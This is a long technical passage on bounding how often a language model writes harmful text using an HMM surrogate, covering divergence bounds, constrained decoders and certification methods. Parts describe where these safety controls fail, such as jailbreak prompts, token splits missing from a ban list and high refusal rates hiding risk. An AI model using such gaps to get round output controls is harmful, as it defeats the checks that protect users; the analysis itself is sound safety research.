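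The limit falls slowly as q(A) shrinks. If the surrogate gives A a probability of one in a billion instead of one in a million, the limit only falls from 0.0016 to 0.0008. For very small q(A), the limit is roughly KL(p‖q) divided by ln(1/q(A)), and the logarithm grows slowly. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) finds the same logarithmic decline in the worst case for quantities with power-law tails, even when the KL divergence is bounded in both directions at once.

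Showing that p(A) is at most ten times q(A) would require a divergence below 0.000014 nats for the whole text. There is no useful lower bound on p(A) either, because a language model that never writes the harmful texts, and otherwise follows q, has a divergence from q of only 0.000001 nats.

### The direction of the divergence

The published comparison of training objectives reports KL(q‖p), the average log ratio over texts drawn from the surrogate, instead of KL(p‖q). The data processing inequality also applies to KL(q‖p), but it gives a weaker limit of about 1 − e^(−KL(q‖p)). When the divergence is 0.01 nats, this limit is 0.01, six times the limit from KL(p‖q).

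KL(q‖p) is an average over texts drawn from the surrogate, which almost never contain the harm. If the language model puts an extra 1% of its probability on harmful texts that the surrogate almost never produces, KL(q‖p) rises only slightly, because all the other texts become 1% less likely.

The table gives the largest p(A) that each bound allows when q(A) = 0.000001.

| Divergence for the whole text, in nats | Pinsker | Yes-or-no bound from KL(p‖q) | Yes-or-no bound from KL(q‖p) |
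|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.00023 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.0016 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.012 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| 10 | no limit | 0.76 | above 0.9999 |
| 14 | no limit | no limit | above 0.9999 |

The bound from KL(p‖q) rules nothing out once the divergence reaches 13.8 nats, which is ln(1/q(A)) when the surrogate's probability of harm, q(A), is one in a million. At that divergence, the language model's answers could all be harmful. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, state the general condition for an informative bound, which is that the KL divergence from the true model to the reference model must be smaller than the negative logarithm of the event's probability under the reference model.

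### Limiting the ratio

Averages allow large errors on rare texts. A limit on the error of each text separately is far more powerful. If p(y) ≤ M × q(y) for every harmful text y, then adding up both sides over A gives

p(A) ≤ M × q(A)

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, apply this bound to copyright. Their reference model is trained without access to a given work, and they limit how many times more likely the deployed model can be than the reference model to write any particular output. The same factor then limits how many times more likely the deployed model is to reproduce the work.

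Suppose the surrogate gives A a probability of 0.000001, and the language model never gives a token more than 1.01 times the surrogate's probability. Over 100 tokens, M is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, so p(A) is at most 0.0000027. This ratio allows a KL divergence of up to 1 nat. If we knew only that divergence, the yes-or-no bound would be 0.095, about 35,000 times higher. The ratio needs to hold only for harmful texts, so the surrogate's errors on other texts, such as recipes, don't affect the bound.

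For some pairs of models, M follows from how one is built from the other. For example, nucleus sampling at 90% raises the probability of each token it keeps by a factor of at most 1/0.9. Over 32 tokens, it can therefore raise the probability of any text, and so the probability of harm, by a factor of at most about 29 relative to unrestricted sampling. But an HMM and a neural network have no such built-in relation.

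The bound is weak when the reference model is itself likely to produce the unwanted text. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a copyrighted text and an instruction to print it. Even a model that never saw the text in training will print it, so the bound on the deployed model's probability of doing so is also high. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that models can satisfy the ratio condition and still enable verbatim copying.

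### Between an average and a worst case

Rényi divergences fill the gap between the KL divergence and the worst-case ratio. They average a power of the ratio p(y)/q(y), so large ratios count for more. For any order α above 1, define

R_α = (the sum over y of p(y)^α × q(y)^(1−α))^(1/(α−1))

*Quantum Oracle Distribution Switching and Applications to Falcon and Ring Signatures* (2026), a cryptography paper, uses this multiplicative form; other works take its logarithm. It leads to the bound

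p(A) ≤ (R_α × q(A))^((α−1)/α)

The case α = 2 has a short proof. Write each p(y) as (p(y)/√q(y)) × √q(y) and sum over A. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the result is at most the square root of the sum of p(y)²/q(y) times the square root of q(A). The sum of p(y)²/q(y) over all texts is 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another standard measure of distance. So

p(A) ≤ √((1 + χ²) × q(A))

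The square root is costly for rare events. With q(A) = 0.000001, the limit is never below 0.001, even if the two models are identical. A slightly different use of the same inequality, applied to the difference between the models, avoids this:

p(A) ≤ q(A) + √(χ² × q(A) × (1 − q(A)))

With χ² = 0.01, this gives 0.0001, about a hundred times the surrogate's figure. A KL divergence of the same size allowed 1,600 times.

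Higher orders weaken the effect of the root. With R_α held at 2.7, the bound on p(A) is 0.0016 for α = 2, 0.00007 for α = 4 and 0.00001 for α = 10. As α goes to infinity, R_α becomes the largest ratio M and the bound becomes M × q(A). But R_α grows with α, and its value at high orders depends on the rarest texts. Dupuis and colleagues therefore compute the bound for every order and keep the lowest, building on *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013).

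We can also limit the ratio for most texts and set the others aside. Harmful texts with a ratio of at most M contribute no more than M × q(A), and the rest contribute no more than their total probability:

p(A) ≤ M × q(A) + the probability under p that p(y)/q(y) exceeds M

Vyas and colleagues prove a version of this for models whose log ratio usually stays close to its average. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study the last term, which they call the coverage profile, and prove that it is at most KL(p‖q)/(ln M − 1) for M of at least e. In the running example, with a divergence of 0.01 nats, the bound is tightest when M is about 400, which limits p(A) to 0.0024. This is a little looser than the yes-or-no bound of 0.0016, but it shows how much each kind of text contributes. Texts whose ratio is at most M account for only 0.0004, and the other 0.0020 allows for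 texts that the surrogate might have missed almost completely.

### How the error grows with length

The KL divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token:

KL(p‖q) = the sum over t of the average, over texts so far drawn from p, of the divergence between the two models' predictions for token t

A small error per token therefore adds up to a large one over a long text. At 0.01 nats per token, a 32-token text has a divergence of 0.32 nats, and the yes-or-no bound for q(A) = 0.000001 is 0.034. At 1,000 tokens, the divergence is 10 nats and the bound is 0.76. In models that Chen and colleagues trained on a graph reasoning task, the divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to sequence length. They also prove that this growth can occur even when there is only one parameter to fit and the model family contains the true distribution.

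Per-token ratios multiply rather than add. For the ratio bound to give any limit on a one-in-a-million event, M must be below a million, which allows a factor of at most 1.54 per token over 32 tokens and 1.15 over 100.

The published surrogates are far from meeting these requirements. For the 512-state EM surrogate that Liu and colleagues tested, KL(q‖p) is 1.60 nats per token, or about 51 nats over 32 tokens. The resulting upper bound on p(A) is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻²³, which is useless in practice. If KL(p‖q) were the same size, the stronger bound would also be uninformative unless q(A) were below about 6 × 10⁻²³.

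Liu and colleagues don't report KL(p‖q), but we can estimate it by subtracting GPT-2 Large's entropy from the surrogate's average negative log-probability on GPT-2 Large's text, which is 6.09 nats per token. They don't report the entropy either. As a rough substitute, we use the perplexity of GPT-2 Large's text under GPT-2 XL in the detoxification tests, which was 25.57, or 3.24 nats per token. This gives an estimate of 2.85 nats per token, or 91 nats over 32 tokens.

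This probably overstates the gap, since those texts followed a prompt and came from nucleus sampling, which makes them more predictable. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value. For the bound to give any limit at q(A) = 0.000001, the gap would have to be below 0.43 nats per token. That would require GPT-2 Large's next-token entropy to be above 5.66 nats, which is the entropy of a uniform choice among 287 tokens.

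The LTLA experiments provide a separate check. Yidou-Weng and colleagues cut next-token perplexity by 60% compared with a standard HMM, a gain of 0.92 nats per token. On average, no model can predict GPT-2's text better than GPT-2 can, so the standard HMM must have been at least 0.92 nats per token away from GPT-2. Over 32 tokens, that is about 29 nats, and the bound is uninformative unless q(A) is below about 2 in 10¹³.

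These estimates are arithmetic on published averages, not measurements by either team. Liu and colleagues also report a mean squared error between the two models' log-probabilities. If that error is also per token, comparing it across their surrogates implies a gap of at most 0.8 nats for the EM surrogate, which conflicts with the 0.92 from LTLA. Either the surrogates differ in quality or the squared error uses other units.

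q(A) can be accurate even when the bound is empty, because errors on individual texts can cancel within an event. So p(A) might be close to one in a million, but the measured fit gives no reason to believe that it is.

### Why average fit can't certify a tail

A much better surrogate would help, but someone would still have to prove that it was good enough. Both models can score any text, so we can estimate the KL divergence by drawing texts from the language model and averaging ln p(y) − ln q(y). Chen and colleagues note that being able to do this is unusual, because the true probabilities of training data are normally unknown.

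However, the estimate would have to be very precise. If p(A) is 0.00001 instead of 0.000001, the divergence may rise by only 0.000014 nats. If the log ratio typically varies by 1 nat from text to text, reducing the standard error to 0.000014 takes about five billion texts. By comparison, if a judge reads 300,000 answers sampled directly from the language model and finds none harmful, we can conclude with 95% confidence that p(A) is below 0.00001.

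The largest ratio M is even harder to establish from samples, because it may occur on a text that never appears in them. Suppose we fix M in advance, draw n texts from the language model and find no ratio above M. With 95% confidence, the texts with larger ratios have a total probability of at most about 3/n, so

p(A) ≤ M × q(A) + 3/n

If the judge finds no harm in n sampled texts, direct sampling gives the bound 3/n without a surrogate. The surrogate saves the judge's work, and the same n texts can be used for every event, but it doesn't reduce the number of texts the language model has to generate.

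Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a biased coin. If heads is rare and the fitting data contain only tails, maximum likelihood gives heads a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the coverage profile is small, because only heads, which is rare, has an excessive ratio of true to fitted probability. They want to draw many answers and keep the best, so missing a few rare answers matters little. When the rare outcome is the harm event, however, its probability is the quantity we want to bound, so we can't ignore it.

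Average fit can even improve while the tail gets worse. In the graph reasoning task, the KL divergence kept improving during training, but the coverage profile sometimes got worse.

*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) also gives direct evidence that fitted models make larger errors on rarer texts. LeBrun et al. trained a GPT-2-medium model on web text and used it as the true distribution. They sampled a million sequences from it, trained new neural networks on them, and compared the probabilities that the original model and the new networks gave to 500,000 fresh sequences. The new networks gave these sequences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sequences. They also gave too much probability to deliberately garbled sequences.

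Some underestimation is unavoidable. On texts drawn from the true model, any imperfect copy must underestimate log-probability on average, because the KL divergence can't be negative. The more informative result is that the error grows as texts get rarer, even though some of the new networks had the same architecture as the model they were copying. An HMM is a much cruder imitation, so it may do worse. But LeBrun and colleagues studied texts that were individually improbable, and a harmful text isn't necessarily less probable than a harmless one of the same length.

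Their results also show why the check must use fresh texts. After about five rounds of training, GPT-2-medium's error was close to zero on its training sequences, regardless of how rare they were, but its error on new sequences never disappeared.

### One prompt can be much worse than the average

The bounds apply to one prompt at a time, but published measures of fit are averages over many prompts. If the average divergence is 0.01 nats, one prompt in ten thousand could still have a divergence of 100 nats, and the surrogate's estimate for that prompt would be useless.

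The log h limit makes such prompts easy to construct for an HMM. If the language model reliably repeats a ten-digit number from the prompt, an HMM with 32,768 states gives the correct number an average probability of at most about 3 in a million. So the ratio M is 300,000 or more for at least one number, however well the HMM was fitted. Each additional digit multiplies this minimum by ten.

Harmful prompts can have the same structure. A user might paste a dangerous text and ask the model to repeat it or change a few details. The language model's answer would then depend on far more of the prompt than the HMM's hidden state can hold.

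One solution is to adjust the language model's output as it writes, so that the ratio of a text's probability under the model to its probability under the surrogate can't exceed a chosen limit M. The bound M × q(A) then holds by construction, but only for the modified system.

### What can survive a poor fit

A few statements hold however bad the surrogate is. If the automaton can't reach an accepting state in the tokens that remain, the event is impossible under any model. For example, a four-token phrase can't be completed in the next three tokens unless the text already ends with the start of it. A zero probability from the HMM's own tables doesn't prove that the event is impossible, because it may only mean that the fitting data never contained the harmful text.

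The surrogate may also rank prefixes correctly even when its probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose it understates the harm probability of every prefix by a factor between 50 and 200. A prefix it puts at one in a million could then have a true harm probability as high as one in 5,000. But if the surrogate's estimate for one prefix is more than four times its estimate for another, the first prefix's true harm probability is also higher. This ranking would be enough to decide how to allocate a limited number of samples or which answers to send to a stronger judge. With labelled texts, it could also help to set an alarm threshold.

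A small KL divergence between the surrogate and the language model doesn't guarantee that the surrogate ranks prefixes correctly by risk. If the surrogate gives two prefixes risks of 0.0001 and 0.000001, and the divergence is 0.01 nats for each, the true harm probability could be zero for the first and 0.0016 for the second, which reverses their order. Assuming that the surrogate errs by the same factor on every prefix requires separate support, which only a comparison with the language model's actual outputs can provide.

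Such a comparison is practical for events common enough to count, but a ranking that is right for common events may be wrong for rare ones. It may also be wrong when the risk depends on a detail that the surrogate loses, as the HMM lost the difference between coach and employee. Two prompts that differed only in such a detail would get nearly equal risk values, even if one was far more dangerous.

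## Which guarantees can be enforced while the model writes?

A decoder is the program that turns a language model's next-token probabilities into text. It can enforce a guarantee about the output by changing those probabilities at each step or by rejecting a finished answer. The guarantee applies to the language model and decoder together, so it no longer holds if someone runs the same model with an ordinary decoder.

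Three rules of this kind place increasingly strict requirements on the surrogate. A ban on forbidden texts only requires the surrogate to have zeros in the right places. A limit on the expected risk value also requires a starting value low enough to be useful. A cap on the ratio between two models' probabilities requires the models to be close, because otherwise the decoder rejects most answers.

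### Ruling out forbidden texts

Suppose an automaton separates permitted texts from forbidden ones. GeLaTo (Zhang, Dang and colleagues) and its successor Ctrl-G (Zhang, Kung and colleagues) steer the language model by weighting each possible next token by the surrogate's probability that the finished text will be permitted. If no permitted text can follow a token, its weight is zero and the decoder never draws it.

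If the surrogate gives a partial text a positive probability of ending as a permitted text, we call the partial text open. If the prompt is open, the output is always permitted. The surrogate's probability for the current text is an average of its probabilities after each possible next token. When this average is positive, at least one token must keep the text open. Tokens that close it have weight zero, so the decoder draws one that keeps it open. The finished text is therefore also open. Its surrogate probability is 1 if the automaton accepts it as permitted and 0 otherwise, so it must be permitted.

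The proof depends only on whether a probability is zero or positive, so a surrogate whose probabilities for typical texts are off by a factor of 10²² supports this guarantee as well as a perfect one would.

A program can enforce a ban on phrases without a surrogate, by blocking the last token of a phrase whenever the rest of it has just appeared. The surrogate's values help fluency because they steer the text away from banned phrases early. Zhang, Kung and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sentence that must end in "in the park". A tool that only blocks impossible tokens wrote a fragment about something else and attached the phrase to it, whereas Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

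### What can break the ban

The automaton must describe the forbidden or required texts exactly, token by token. In an example from Zhang, Dang and colleagues, the tokeniser splits "frisbee" into "fr", "is" and "bee". They list the tokens for every inflected form of a required word, and also require a space, a comma or the end of the text after it, so that "snowman" does not count as "snow". Omissions are more serious for a forbidden word, because any spelling or token split missing from the automaton can appear in the output.

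The guarantee holds only for a fixed number of tokens. A required word may be missing if the program stops early, and a forbidden word may appear if it writes past the planned end without extending the calculation.

The surrogate must give positive probability to every permitted text. If it wrongly gives one zero probability, the decoder can never write that text, though the error doesn't let any forbidden text through. If it wrongly gives zero probability to every permitted continuation, all the weights are zero and the decoder cannot continue.

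Rounding can create such zeros. A typical 32-token text has a probability of about e⁻¹⁹⁵, or 10⁻⁸⁵, under the fitted surrogates, and a standard 32-bit number can't hold a positive value much below 10⁻⁴⁵. Programs avoid this by using logarithms or by rescaling the belief after each token. Rounding can also turn a true zero into a positive number, which is worse because it makes a forbidden token possible. This can happen if a program subtracts the forbidden probability from 1 instead of adding up the permitted branches.

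Truncated sampling can also leave the decoder with no valid next token. Suppose three tokens remain and the text must end in "in the park", so the next token has to be "in". If nucleus sampling has already discarded "in" as too improbable, every remaining candidate has weight zero. Multiplying the model's probabilities by the surrogate's weights before discarding any tokens solves this.

### Results and costs of hard constraints

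Each CommonGen example has three to five required words, which may appear in any inflected form. The table shows the test-set results that Zhang, Kung and colleagues report. All four methods use versions of GPT-2 Large.

| Method | Sentences with all the words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 47.0% | 24.6 |
| A*esque | 98.8% | 28.2 |
| GeLaTo | 100% | 29.0 |
| Ctrl-G | 100% | 31.5 |

FUDGE trains a neural classifier to predict whether a partial text will satisfy the constraint, and A*esque searches for likely sentences that contain the required words. Neither guarantees success, even though both used language models fine-tuned to write sentences from given words. GeLaTo and Ctrl-G did not need this fine-tuning for these results. When Zhang, Dang and colleagues reran A*esque, they obtained 97.9% instead of 98.8%. Ctrl-G also reached 100% when the test required more than five words.

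Since success follows from the proof, a result below 100% would have indicated a programming error or a broken condition.

Constraints like these seem to reduce fluency only slightly. In a story-writing test with TULU2-7B, human raters scored Ctrl-G's continuations from 1 to 5. The average was 4.13 without constraints and 3.96 when the text had to contain given phrases and stay within a word limit. For passages inserted into the middle of a story, the average was 3.77 without constraints and 3.59 with them. Each scored text was the best of 128 versions, so the drop may be larger for a single draw.

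GeLaTo's searches also took longer. With five required words and a wide search, GeLaTo took about 128 seconds per sentence, while GPT-2 Large took 34 seconds with the same search width.

Hard constraints normally cause no refusals, because the decoder can always find a permitted text. Their main weakness for safety is that they ban only the proxy event, not a harmful verdict from the judge.

### Limiting the expected risk

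If the words on a list appear mostly in warnings and news reports, it may be better to limit how often the model writes them than to ban them completely.

A decoder can use the surrogate's risk value r to limit the probability that its output falls in the proxy event A. At every step, it computes the value r would take after each candidate token, then sets its sampling probabilities so that the expected next value is no higher than the current one. This keeps the probability of A at or below the initial risk value, however poor the surrogate is.

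To prove this, write d for the decoder's modified distribution, r₀ for the risk value after the prompt, and r_t for the risk value after t more tokens. The rule makes the average of r₁, over all first tokens the decoder might draw, at most r₀. Whatever the first token is, the average of r₂ over the possible second tokens is at most r₁. Averaging over the first tokens as well shows that the overall average of r₂ is at most that of r₁, and so at most r₀. The same step works for every later token:

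E[r_n] ≤ E[r_{n−1}] ≤ … ≤ E[r₁] ≤ r₀

Here E is the average over texts drawn from d. Once the text is complete, r_n is 1 if the text is in A and 0 if it isn't. The average of r_n is therefore exactly d(A), so d(A) ≤ r₀. The proof does not use the language model's own probabilities.

A suitable token always exists. The surrogate's current risk value is an average of the values that could come next:

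r(text so far) = the sum over tokens y of q(y | text so far) × r(text so far, y)

The values after different tokens can't all be above their own average, so at least one is at or below the current value. If nothing else works, the decoder can put all its probability on that token. (If the surrogate gives a token zero probability, its risk value is undefined. Setting the value to 1 from then on keeps the proof valid.)

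An exact surrogate has an advantage over a neural network that predicts risk directly from the text. The network's predicted risk for a text need not equal the probability-weighted average of its predictions after each possible next token, so the decoder could reach a text where every next token raises the predicted risk. The LTLA surrogate of Yidou-Weng and colleagues has a similar problem. It takes a new belief from the language model's internal state after each token, so the risk can jump above the value the decoder had just checked. An HMM with fixed tables and an ordinary forward pass avoids both problems.

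### A worked step

Suppose the current risk value is 0.02 and there are three possible next tokens. The table compares the language model's probabilities with three modified versions.

| Risk value after the token | Language model | Steering by 1 − r | Moving probability | Smallest KL change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.523 | 0.646 | 0.619 |
| 0.02 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.300 | 0.329 |
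| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| **Expected next value** | **0.0485** | **0.042** | **0.020** | **0.020** |

With the language model's own probabilities, the expected next value is 0.5 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.0485, more than twice the current value. Ordinary steering multiplies each probability by 1 − r and rescales, which lowers the expected value only to 0.042.

Moving probability from the riskiest token to the safest lowers the expected value by 0.195 per unit moved. Meeting the limit requires a reduction of 0.0285, so the decoder moves 0.0285/0.195 = 0.146 of the probability, the smallest amount that meets the limit. The last column shows the result of multiplying each original probability by e^(−λr), with λ about 8, and rescaling. Of all the distributions that meet the limit, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the modified probabilities to the original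 ones.

Ordinary steering breaks the limit here because the language model gives the risky token more probability than the surrogate does. If the two models assigned the same next-token probabilities, steering by 1 − r would always satisfy the rule.

However, 0.042 is the expected risk value after one step, not the final probability of harm. A token that completes a text in A has a risk value of 1, so steering by 1 − r gives it zero weight. If the program steers this way through the last token, it enforces a complete ban. For an event that an automaton can check, the risk-value rule is therefore the weaker guarantee, but it has the advantage of allowing some of the listed texts.

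The rule can limit graded scores. If r is the surrogate's expected harm score for the finished text, the same proof shows that the decoder's average final score is at most r₀. Ordinary steering lacks this limit. TRACE's product of token weights rarely reaches zero, so steering may never block a text completely.

### How a poor surrogate makes the rule costly

A bad surrogate can't make the bound false, but it can make it too weak to be useful or so strict that the answers get worse. Suppose a user asks what a listed word means, and the language model would use the word in half of its answers. If the surrogate fails to account for the question and starts with a risk value of one in a million, the decoder can allow the word in at most one in a million answers, so the answers are likely to be evasive or strange. If the surrogate instead starts at 0.3 for a harmless prompt, the decoder has plenty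 of freedom, but the bound only guarantees that listed words appear in at most 30% of answers.

The rule doesn't require refusals by itself, but if a deployer wants a limit of 0.001, the decoder has to either refuse prompts that start above that limit or use a stricter version of the rule.

Such a version exists in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each state a "safety level", roughly the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state that the program may still allow. This level can't be lower than an upper estimate of the risk of the safest possible behaviour. For a list of forbidden phrases, that risk is zero, because the decoder can always avoid completing a phrase. The decoder could therefore start with an allowance well below r₀, but the rule approaches a complete ban as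 the allowance approaches zero.

*ProSh* (2025) extends shielding to settings without a model of the environment. It requires that the expected risk after a step approximately equals the current risk, and that at least one course of action stays approximately within the remaining allowance. These conditions match the two parts of the argument above.

The proof uses only elementary probability. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value, and engineers use supermartingales to verify systems that involve chance. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) builds on earlier supermartingale certificates for the probability of staying safe.

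Two literature searches in October 2026 found no language-model decoder that enforces the expected-risk rule, and so no test of how much enforcing it reduces fluency. The searches did not cover decoders based on safety budgets or on barrier functions, a related tool from control theory.

Several recent systems act on estimated risk without this rule. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates the probability that a partial answer will end up unsafe, so that a program can stop it early. This probability is close to r_t, but it concerns the language model's own continuations, as labeled by a judge. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) simulates a program that drops the continuations with the highest risk scores, using 16 partial answers that could continue safely or unsafely. *C-SafeGen* (2026) splits an answer into separate claims, checks each with a guardrail model, and goes back when a check fails.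 Its risk bound is statistical, so it holds with a chosen level of confidence instead of following from a rule at every token.

### Capping the ratio for a whole answer

For ordinary surrogates, nobody can show that the ratio p/q stays below M, so the bound p(A) ≤ M × q(A) is not guaranteed. A decoder can enforce the bound by checking the ratio for each answer and discarding answers whose ratio exceeds M.

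Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use this idea to keep a chatbot on its topic. Their algorithm, VALID, combines a capable language model L with a small guide model G, which they train only on text about the permitted topic. L writes a complete answer y to the prompt x, and the program compares L(y | x), the probability L gave to the answer, with G(y), the probability the guide gives to the same text without seeing the prompt. If y has N tokens, the program accepts it when

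L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

where k sets the allowance per token. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system declines to answer.

In any one round, the system can return y only if L draws it, which happens with probability L(y | x), and only if y passes the check. The probability of returning y in that round is therefore at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Adding up the rounds gives

probability of returning y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

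This bound holds for every prompt, including adversarial ones, because the prompt does not appear on the right-hand side. A jailbreak normally works by making a harmful answer likely, but here making the answer likely raises the ratio and leads to rejection. An off-topic answer therefore passes only if L was unlikely to write it.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. When they set k so that the check rejected 10% of on-topic samples, 95% of the off-topic samples in all three tests had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

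To keep the probability of each off-topic text in the medical test set below 10⁻⁵, the system had to reject 15% of the on-topic answers when it allowed only one attempt. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. When only correct answers that passed the check counted, the score was 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per text and 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰.

### From one text to a harm event

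Each of these bounds applies to a single text, but a harm event contains very many texts. If the limit is 10⁻¹⁰ per text, ten billion wordings of a harmful answer could still have a total probability of 1. Emde and colleagues point out that summing the bounds over all forbidden texts would bound the probability of the whole event, but that this sum is intractable. They instead use the worst text in a finite test set. They suggest that a system answering ten requests a second would need a limit of about 10⁻⁹ to produce an unwanted response about once a year. That calculation covers only one text, and a thousand texts at the same limit could together appear a thousand times as often.

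An HMM in place of the guide would solve the summation problem for events that an automaton can check. If answers have at most n tokens, adding the bounds gives

probability of returning a text in A ≤ T × 2^(kn) × q(A)

and the backward pass computes q(A) exactly. The difficulty moves to the number of refusals. If GPT-2 Large is about 29 nats from a standard HMM over 32 tokens, as the LTLA results suggest, a typical answer is trillions of times as probable under the language model as under the HMM. A cap loose enough for typical answers would therefore be useless unless q(A) were extremely small. A cap of 1,000 would turn a q(A) of one in a million into a bound of one in a thousand for a single attempt, but the system would probably reject most ordinary answers.

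A better neural guide fits the model more closely, but the sum over the event again becomes infeasible to compute. Emde and colleagues' best setting for separating on-topic from off-topic medical samples was k = 5.35, which allows a factor of about 41 per token, or about 10⁵¹ over 32 tokens. The bound can still be tight for a single off-topic text, because the guide makes such texts extremely improbable, but for a whole event it would be useful only if G(A) were far below 10⁻⁵¹.

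A high refusal rate can also hide risk, because the bound counts refusals as harmless. If the system answers only 1% of the time, the share of harmful texts among its answers could be a hundred times the stated bound.

The inequality holds for any set of texts, including those a judge would call harmful, but an exact value of q(A) is available only for the proxy event. Emde and colleagues also describe errors of meaning that the guide can't detect. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about tax returns, but the system might also accept it as an answer to how often someone should shower. They expect the guide to have difficulty distinguishing similar sentences with opposite meanings, so the method can keep a medical chatbot on the topic of medicine without making its advice safe.

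### Limiting the distance at each token

A decoder can also stay close to a reference model by changing each token's probabilities, which reduces fluency somewhat but avoids refusing. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) does this to reduce copying of copyrighted text. It pairs a powerful model with a reference model trained only on openly licensed text, and sets a total budget K for the KL divergence from the output distribution to the reference.

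At each step, the decoder raises each model's probabilities to a power, multiplies them together and rescales the result. It chooses the exponents that keep the result as close as possible to the powerful model without exceeding the step's divergence budget. The divergences add up over the tokens, so the total stays within K. The decoder carries unused budget over to later steps, and starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like text that the powerful model has memorised.

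With a 1.8-billion-parameter reference model and Llama 3.1 70B, generation took 1.1 times as long as with the large model alone. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the powerful model and the reference, and fluency stayed close to the original model's.

A KL budget gives a weak guarantee against rare harm because it limits only the average log ratio, which allows large errors on rare texts. He et al. also show that their guarantee extends to the largest log ratio, and a bound on that ratio limits rare harm far better.

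If the reference is an HMM and the language model's ordinary text is 29 nats or more away from it, a budget of 1 nat would force the decoder to write almost like the HMM.

Both methods need a reference model that rarely produces harm. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) removes the need to know which model that is. Its algorithm takes several models and assumes that some number s of them are safe. In each round, it draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the answer's probability under every model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them. An answer with a high probability under only one model will therefore usually be rejected. After R rounds without an accepted answer, the algorithm declines to answer.

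For every prompt and every set of unsafe texts, the combined system's harm probability is at most R times the average harm probability of the s safest models. For example, if s is 2, R is 100, and two of three models each have a harm probability of one in a million, the combined system's harm probability is at most one in 10,000. Because the bound holds for every set, it applies directly to the texts the judge calls unsafe, without a proxy. But calculating the bound requires already knowing how safe the safest models are.

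The refusal rate is (1 − Z)^R, where Z measures how much the models' distributions overlap. With R = 100, the refusal rate is 0.6% for an overlap of 0.05 and 90% for an overlap of 0.001. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. They also expect the method to work better against a backdoor hidden in one model than against jailbreaks, because the same jailbreak often works on many models and would raise the risk of all of them at once.

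## Can samples and search on the language model correct the surrogate?

A modified decoder can limit the harm a system produces, but it doesn't measure how often the original language model would have written harmful texts. To estimate that, we can take harmful texts from the surrogate, score them with the language model, and use the scores to correct the surrogate's answer. Scoring a given text takes little compute.

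Let A be an event that an automaton can check. Multiplying and dividing each term in the sum for p(A) by q(y) gives

p(A) = q(A) × the average of p(y)/q(y) over texts drawn from q given A

An HMM's backward table gives the first factor, q(A), and also lets the program draw the texts. The program picks each next token with probability proportional to the surrogate's probability for that token times the risk value after it, so every finished text lies in A. The language model can then score each finished text in a single run, because it processes all the tokens at once. Statisticians call this method importance sampling and q the proposal.

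### A case with four harmful texts

Suppose A contains only four texts.

| Text | Surrogate's probability | Language model's probability | Ratio p/q | Share of draws from q given A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 15 | 10% |

The surrogate's total is q(A) = 0.001. The average ratio is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 15 = 2, so the corrected answer is 0.002, which is the language model's true total.

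With a realistic event, the program can't list the texts, so it has to average the ratios over random draws. In this example, about 470 draws reduce the typical error to 10%. Plain sampling from the language model would take about 50,000 texts to reach the same error, because only one in 500 of its texts is harmful.

The surrogate's estimate q(A) can be badly wrong without increasing the number of draws needed. If the surrogate gave every harmful text exactly a thousandth of its probability under the language model, every ratio would be 1,000 and a single draw would give the right answer. As Angell and colleagues note, the ideal proposal produces harmful texts in the same proportions as the language model does. The number of draws needed depends on how far the surrogate's proportions are from the language model's, not on how rare harm is overall.

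### Ratios that the draws miss

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as q gives some probability to every harmful text that p can produce. If q(y) is zero for one of them, sampling never produces that text, and the estimate leaves out its probability under p. An HMM can give a text zero probability if some of its tokens never appeared in the fitting data, but giving every token a tiny probability in every hidden state prevents this.

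Being right on average is a weak guarantee, though. If we add a fifth harmful text, to which the language model gives a probability of 0.001 and the surrogate one in a billion, the true harm probability rises to 0.003. The new text's ratio is a million, but it makes up only one in a million of the surrogate's harmful draws. In 999 out of 1,000 runs of a thousand draws each, it never appears, and the estimate is close to 0.002. In the remaining run it appears once and raises the estimate to about 1.002, although a probability can't exceed 1. The average over all runs is 0.003, but almost no run gives an estimate near it.

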